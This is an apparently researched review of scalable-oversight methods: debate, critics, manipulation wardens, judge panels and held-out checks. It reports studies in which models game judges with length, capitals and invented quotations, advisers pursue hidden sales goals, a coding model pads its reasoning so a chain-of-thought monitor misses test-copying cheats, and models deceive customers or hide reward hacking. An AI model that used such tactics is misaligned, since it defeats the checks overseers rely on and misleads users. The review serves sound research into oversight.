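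Two simpler remedies made matters worse. In one, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, as annotators do in RLHF. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw only one solution. In the other, the proposer had to write its work in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. This did not protect the judge from a proposer that was also learning how to win. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

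#### Critics can exploit the judge too

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to penalize critiques over a word limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 in different runs. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

The limit reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Critics found real gaps in the reasoning, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems and wrote in bold and capitals. The standard instructions told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded anything because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Critics trained against a judge with its own reasoning switched off invented quotations. Letting the proposer answer the critic helped this weakened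 judge considerably, although the proposer also began to write in capitals and make accusations.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title, argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter. Developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic can act like a defense lawyer who attacks the prosecution's case whether or not the client is guilty. This is a reasonable argument about training, but it doesn't apply to a product that shows users the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also accept that a length limit could stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. And debate works only if the two models compete, because they could easily fool the judge by cooperating.

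Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions, as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the version with a second round, the critic also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, and ended between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers.

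A judge that gets worse can still train a better proposer. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, accepts 30% and 10%. Youden's index $J$, the difference between those two rates, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 but stays positive, so right solutions still receive more reward on average. The later judge would be a very poor final check, because it would reject 70% of right solutions.

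The results from Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed, and they warn against reading much into the comparison between methods. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one reason the two studies differ is that Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of the problems and limited the length of its reasoning. The critic's word limit may matter too. In both studies, the proposer improved while the critic learned tricks, so whether the judge stays reliable seems to depend on how well the developers balance the proposer and the critic.

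It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the opponent's arguments. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that a fixed judge became less accurate in consultancy as the adviser grew more capable, but not in debate. Yet debate barely beat an alternative with no opponent, which combined the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. The opponent may mainly have made the judge harder to exploit, without exposing falsehoods in the way Irving and colleagues had hoped. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on ten programming questions. Picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed that effect, but optimizing the critic as well added no statistically significant benefit.

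### What a critic has to offer

A critic is useful only if it has knowledge that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles with five pairings of a strong model and a weaker judge. The judge received the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic could agree or disagree with that answer, so it never had to argue for something false.

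In three of the five pairings of critic and judge, adding a critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the judge rejected about as many right answers. In the other two, it made no difference. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through a counterexample. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding fits the earlier point about quotations, which also protect only a judge who looks them up.

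A single independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. An organization that wants help checking answers may therefore not need a full debate. Later rounds may still help during training, where the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did gain from a rebuttal.

In each of the five pairings, the critic and the judge came from the same model family. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the work, commented that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers replied that they thought this was likely and would test it.

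Two advisers can also work together to resolve a disagreement instead of competing to persuade the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models that disagreed to find the exact point at issue and change their minds if the other had the better case. On difficult expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the researchers assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, so the method depends on a shared goal that debate was designed not to need. Two copies of a model trained on approval might quickly agree on the same persuasive but wrong answer.

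### A third party on the user's side

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tried a simpler arrangement with 120 people. A second model, the *warden*, read the user's conversation with an AI adviser and sent the user a private note if it detected signs of manipulation, but it couldn't block anything. The tasks were hiring a candidate, choosing an investment, picking a business strategy and deciding which files a coding assistant could open.

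In half of the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, even though the warden was the weaker model. The benefit was smallest in hiring, where the 19-point difference was not statistically significant. The warden's false alarms, a problem human-automation researchers would recognize, lowered the rate of correct decisions by 8.6 points when the adviser was honest.

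Whether a warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. If one conversation in 100 is manipulative, a warden on all 100 prevents about 0.35 bad decisions and spoils about 8.5 good ones. If preventing a bad decision and spoiling a good one are equally important, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. This probably underrates the warden, since some of the "spoiled" decisions were sensible compromises, such as sending the coding assistant a single file instead of opening a whole folder. Still, a warden makes more sense for a high-pressure sales chat than for everyday questions.

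The manipulative adviser was following instructions to pursue its goal and had not been trained against the warden. If a developer trained an adviser on users' decisions while a warden was also advising them, training would favor advice that persuaded users despite the warden. A warden that looks for manipulation could also miss an ordinary wrong answer in a neutral tone, which Fan and colleagues found to be the most persuasive kind.

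### When judges share a blind spot

Adding judges is an old remedy for unreliable judgment. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge.

Real panels of AI judges fall in between, often close to the bad end. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. A standard formula for averages shows how this can happen. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

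$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and ninety would be worth only 2.2. Some earlier evidence in favor of panels compared them with the average member. That is an easy test to pass, since an organization could instead use the best member alone.

*SLMJury* (2026) compared panels of small models with the best single judge at deciding whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models checked another automatic judge. On 82 of that judge's 83 confident errors, the median verdict of the three models was the same wrong answer.

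To give the judges a shared weakness, Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of one model and instructed some copies to hold a false belief about the topic. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably help. When copies discussed the case, members in the minority tended to give way, and in panels of three they gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer less often (18.7%) than a wrong one (25.8%). Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven, while accuracy fell slightly in panels of copies. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

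Shared errors do more damage when an adviser can choose what the judge has to decide. In *recursive debate*, discussed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the debaters break a hard question into simpler ones until they reach one a person can judge. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win such a debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also treats these errors as a weak point of debate.

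A judge who is accurate on average can still be misled by a dishonest debater. Suppose a judge gets 2% of simple claims wrong, and always the same ones. A debater who could steer the argument towards any of 50 unrelated claims would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). Asking the judge again would give the same wrong verdict, and so would asking a second judge who shares the misconception.

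Voudouris and colleagues argue that a diverse jury could reduce the danger, because a debater would then need a claim that most jurors get wrong. They also predict that a jury with a shared bias would not help, which matches the result from Carro and colleagues' panels of copies. But the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued for fixed statements and could not search for the jurors' weak spots, so the experiment doesn't show how a diverse jury would hold up against a debater that did.

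Even a diverse panel can fail to use its members' knowledge. Suppose three judges each independently approve 90% of right answers. One has specialist knowledge and approves only 20% of answers containing a certain kind of error, while the other two approve 90% of them.

| Rule for approving an answer | Right answers approved | Such errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three approve | 97% | 85% |
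| All three approve | 73% | 16% |

A majority vote approves most of these errors because the one judge who can see them is outvoted. Requiring unanimity catches most of them but also rejects more than a quarter of the right answers. An organization could avoid some of those wrong rejections by sending split verdicts to an expert, and it would also learn which errors only one judge can see.

If developers use the panel's verdicts as a reward, the voting rule also affects which errors remain after training. When the reward requires unanimous approval, training discourages any error that at least one member can catch, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that every member misses. Under a majority vote, training can leave in place, or even reward, errors that only the specialist catches. More varied judges leave fewer errors for training to favor, but once a panel's verdicts have been used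 in training, agreement among its members is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

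## Does it help to keep some checks out of training?

A judge's agreement stays informative if developers never use the judge's verdicts to train the model being judged. A test or judge kept out of training in this way is a *held-out check*. Interface researchers had little reason to consider this remedy, because a pilot's reactions to an autopilot never changed the autopilot. Developers who train on approval have to decide which observations to use for training and which to use only for measuring the model.

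The worked example of selection began with 70% correct outputs, 20% visible errors and 10% hidden errors, and ended with 87.5% correct outputs and 12.5% hidden errors. Suppose the developer also has two held-out checks. Both approve 90% of correct outputs and, before training, 30% of errors. The "different" check approves 30% of every kind of error. The "similar" check has much the same weaknesses as the training judge, so it approves only 5% of visible errors but 80% of hidden ones.

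| Check | Errors approved before training | Errors approved after training | Approved outputs that are wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 43% | 90% | 12.5% |
| Held-out, different weaknesses | 30% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Held-out, similar weaknesses | 30% | 80% | 11.3% |

The different check stays as useful after training as before because training never favored the errors it misses. It approves 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so its approval triples the odds that an output is right. Approval by the training judge doubles those odds at the start of training but doesn't change them by the end. By then, approval by the similar check barely changes them either, although the similar and different checks had the same average error rate before training.

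Holding a check out of training means giving up the improvement it could have produced as a reward. If the developer rewarded only outputs that both the training judge and the different check approved, one more round of selection would cut the error rate from 12.5% to 4.5%, and a second round would cut it to 1.6%. After that, errors that both miss would remain, and neither could measure them. The developer can also reach 4.5% by leaving the model unchanged and filtering its outputs with the different check. This keeps the check out of training, but requires running it on every output and discarding one correct output in ten.

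### A test that training could not wear down

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found that training defeated one kind of check while a held-out check kept working. They trained a small Llama model to write short programs. Each prompt showed the model one test, and the model earned the reward by passing it. They kept additional tests for each problem out of training.

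When the visible test was the only check in the reward, 98.4% of the programs at the end of training passed it but failed at least one held-out test, and none passed every test. Most of the cheating programs just contained the answer the visible test expected. For example, if a test requires a function to turn 3 into 9, a program that always returns 9 will pass.

Zhou and Tao then added a penalty from a monitor. Two of their monitors cut the model's written reasoning short, made the model answer at once, and measured how often that early answer matched the final one. A model that copies the expected answer doesn't need to reason first, so an early match suggests cheating. On programs from before the monitors entered training, both separated cheating from honest work moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

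After training with these penalties, the monitor's median reading was zero in all six runs, but the share of cheating programs ranged from 9% to 94%. The model had learned to open its reasoning with generic planning and filler, which pushed the cheat past the last part the monitor checked. The difference between runs showed up only in the held-out tests. The experiment used three runs per monitor, one small model and a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it provides little evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere. But it does show that a low reading is not proof of good behavior once the reading is part of the reward.

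### Accidents and spillover

Developers can intend to keep a check out of training and fail to do so. Many current models write out their reasoning (*chain of thought*) before they answer. This reasoning often shows that the model is about to take a shortcut, so reading it is a popular check. A training run at Google shows what can happen when training acts directly on the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

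If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start (89 mentioned, 11 unmentioned) would become 126 at the end (80 mentioned, 46 unmentioned). Someone counting suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less often, but not that it caused the extra hacking.

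Companies have also exposed the reasoning to the reward by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. Redwood Research thinks that a person who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught it in a few hours. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples would almost certainly include an affected one. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. For rare leaks, Redwood Research suggests altering only the reasoning in a transcript and seeing whether the reward changes. It guesses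 that a process to catch most faults of this kind would take a couple of person-weeks to set up, which is very little work to protect a check.

OpenAI reports that an automated scan found graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but says OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Its main reservation is that an average score could hold steady even if a model had stopped mentioning one rare and serious thing, such as a goal its developers would object to.

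The results of Google's and OpenAI's runs are compatible. Google's run put direct pressure on the reasoning, while OpenAI's graders apparently gave little weight to the reasoning they could see. The damage probably depends on how strongly the reward responds to the check, and a leak affecting 1% or 2% of episodes may do very little.

A check can also weaken without any leak. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which rewarding only the final output can make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so the reward reinforces both. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with the usual penalty for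 drifting from the starting model learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One possible reason is that the starting model seldom writes about cheating, so honest-sounding text incurs a smaller penalty.

### Held-out checks with the same blind spot

The table's "similar" check is realistic. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial judge called Jev, which gives the probability that a response is harmful. If Jev is at least 93% confident either way, its verdict stands. Otherwise, a stronger judge can decide. A harmful response that Jev confidently passes therefore never reaches the stronger judge.

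Among 267 responses that people had labeled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30. Lee and colleagues ran two other safety classifiers on the same responses, and these confidently missed 11% and 12% of them. If their mistakes had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed about three of Jev's 30, but they missed 15 and 16. A developer who trained on Jev and held out either classifier would have a check that catches most harmful responses but only about half of those Jev confidently passes.

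Lee and colleagues then trained small models with Jev's probability as the reward and used two held-out judges to measure the harm that Jev confidently passed. According to the main held-out judge, this harm fell in all 11 runs, including one Llama run where it went from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But it usually made up a growing share of the remaining harm. The same thing happens in the worked example, where the model improves and the judge gets worse at catching the harm that is left.

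The form of the reward made a difference. When Lee and colleagues converted Jev's probability into a yes or no, the rate of harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Scores on a standard benchmark of harmful requests still improved in both runs, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have accepted the model.

In another test, Lee and colleagues used one of the two classifiers, WildGuard, as the reward, and their held-out judges disagreed. The main one found no change in how much harm WildGuard let through. The other found a rise from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, and the main held-out judge labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Nobody checked these responses by hand, so the second judge could be wrong. Even so, a developer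 with only the main judge would not have known to investigate.

People checked 200 responses from the runs with Jev, and the final human labels marked as harmful ten that Jev had confidently passed. The stronger judge caught none of the ten, and the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. This could be a blind spot shared across the industry, but some of the ten may be cases on which reasonable people differ. The two annotators never both called any of the ten harmful, and overall they agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The human labels also suggest that the held-out judges overstated the level of harm that Jev passed by a factor of seven to nine.

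Accepting Jev's verdict only when its confidence is at least 99% would narrow the blind spot. Confident misses would fall from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but the stronger judge would have to read 63% of all responses instead of 19%.

#### Why asking the annotators again may not help

Wu's experiment on choice blindness suggests that using people as the held-out check on preference data, for example by asking annotators to explain their choices, would catch little. After a secret swap, participants had to justify the response they had rejected, which the page labeled as the one they had selected. They missed 91% of the swaps.

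One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that people will defend a preference they never expressed, so their explanations are poor evidence that a label is right. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they gave their explanations and may have forgotten choices they had made for good reasons.

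AI judges are not an obvious replacement. When Wu put explicit social pressure on 13 of them to change a stated preference, the median judge did so 91% of the time.

A reward model's accuracy would not reveal bad labels either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, a drop few developers would investigate. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Close calls are presumably also where annotators are least sure. Statistical tests could detect even the 10% corruption, but they needed either several separately trained reward models or a reference known to be clean, and developers ordinarily have neither. A modest set of expert-verified labels, kept out of training, would go some way towards supplying a clean reference.

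### How choosing between models wears out a check

A check kept out of the reward can still shape the model, because developers use its results to decide which version to keep. Part of the problem is that a version can look better than it is by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true error rate of 12.5%, and runs a perfectly accurate held-out check on 400 answers from each. The best-looking version will typically show an error rate of about 9.4%. The developer can correct this just by testing that version again on 400 new questions.

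New questions don't help if the check has a weakness. Say version A is wrong 12% of the time and the check catches 70% of its errors, while version B is wrong 16% of the time and the check catches 40%. The check finds errors in 8.4% of A's answers and 6.4% of B's, so the developer keeps B. If the next 20 versions all start from B and the developer chooses among them in the same way, the developer is selecting for errors that the check misses, as in weeding, but with whole models instead of single outputs.

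Choosing between versions with a held-out check selects much more slowly than training on it, though. Picking one version out of 20 conveys at most as much information as four or five yes-or-no answers, whereas a training run can use many thousands of verdicts. A held-out check should therefore remain useful through a fair number of such choices, especially if the versions don't differ much in which errors they hide.

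How a developer responds to a failed check matters more. Suppose one training recipe in five produces a sound model, and a held-out check passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with another recipe, a model that passes has a 69% chance of being sound. If the developer instead adjusts each failed model until it passes, and the adjustments change only what the check can detect, that chance drops to 20%, the same as with no check. But discarding models requires nearly four training runs for each one that passes, and it works less well if all the recipes share a flaw, as recipes from one company may.

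*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signals of good behavior, because such training can produce good behavior. It accepts that this also rewards misbehavior the signals miss, and that a signal is much more useful for evaluation if nobody has trained on it. It proposes deciding deliberately which signals to use for training and which for evaluation. That seems right, and the experiments on shared blind spots suggest holding out the checks least like those in the reward, even if others are more accurate on average.

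The best checks to keep out of training are often the most expensive. Checking 400 answers would take over 130 hours and cost at least $7,000 at the rate Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers, and specialists would charge more. The developer would have to pay again for each new sample.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach is to make the outputs easier to judge, so that fewer errors are hidden. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics, training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify. The reward depended on the solution being correct and on the weaker model accepting it. Without the correctness requirement, this would be ordinary approval training.

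A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), includes an experiment with a customer-support model that has access to internal engineering data and may falsely deny that a product has a defect. A monitor reads the customer's question and the model's private reasoning, but not its reply, and judges whether the model plans to deceive. In scenarios where the model deceived at least once both before and after training, the share of deceptive replies that the monitor caught rose from 38.6% to 92.6%.

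This is a large effect, and it came from scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training. But the monitor's instructions specified exactly which lie to look for, so the result may not carry over to deceptions that nobody has anticipated. Reasoning that reveals a lie also doesn't stop the model from telling it, so someone still has to read the reasoning and act.

Training a model to produce checkable solutions lowers performance whenever the checker can't follow the method most likely to work. A correct solution that the checker rejects earns no reward, so training steers the model towards simpler methods, and the model may stop solving problems that require a difficult one. This training also requires known answers to the training problems. Kenton and colleagues found that changing only the format, to short numbered steps, is not a substitute.

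A checker is also a training judge if the model is rewarded when the checker accepts a solution, so the model may learn to produce solutions that are easier to accept but no easier to check. To find out whether this has happened, a developer needs a checker that played no part in training.

### Replacing approval with automatic verification

If a program can check whether an answer is right, the developer can leave human approval out of the reward. This works well when the check is complete, as in Wen and colleagues' control experiment with the full set of tests. In their reading task, giving the reward model the full text helped for a similar reason, since the reward could then depend on the evidence.

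The problem starts when verification is incomplete, as the 98.4% in Zhou and Tao's experiment shows. This also happens in the training of leading models. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training, which had to make all the tests in a programming task pass, found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all of its training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found consistent reward hacking across a range of models and settings in the open-model experiments that produced misleading reasoning.

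Incomplete tests did little harm in one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, probably because cheating was harder there, relative to solving the problem, than in Zhou and Tao's study. Zhou and Tao's model could read the only test that counted, and a small penalty for longer code made copying the answer score slightly higher than working it out. A developer can make cheating harder by using many tests and hiding them from the model. Hiding them doesn't fully prevent cheating, since Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that got past simple tests it had never seen.

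Each test used in the reward leaves one fewer for measuring the result. Splitting a large set at random is a poor way to choose which tests to hold out if one person wrote them all, because the held-out tests will probably leave out the same cases as the rest. It would be better to have another programmer write the held-out tests from the problem description, without seeing those in the reward. That roughly doubles the expert time spent on tests.

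No such program exists for much of what people ask of AI models. Software can confirm that a cited case is real, but not that it supports the argument or that the advice is wise. Even in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify every step, a person has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.
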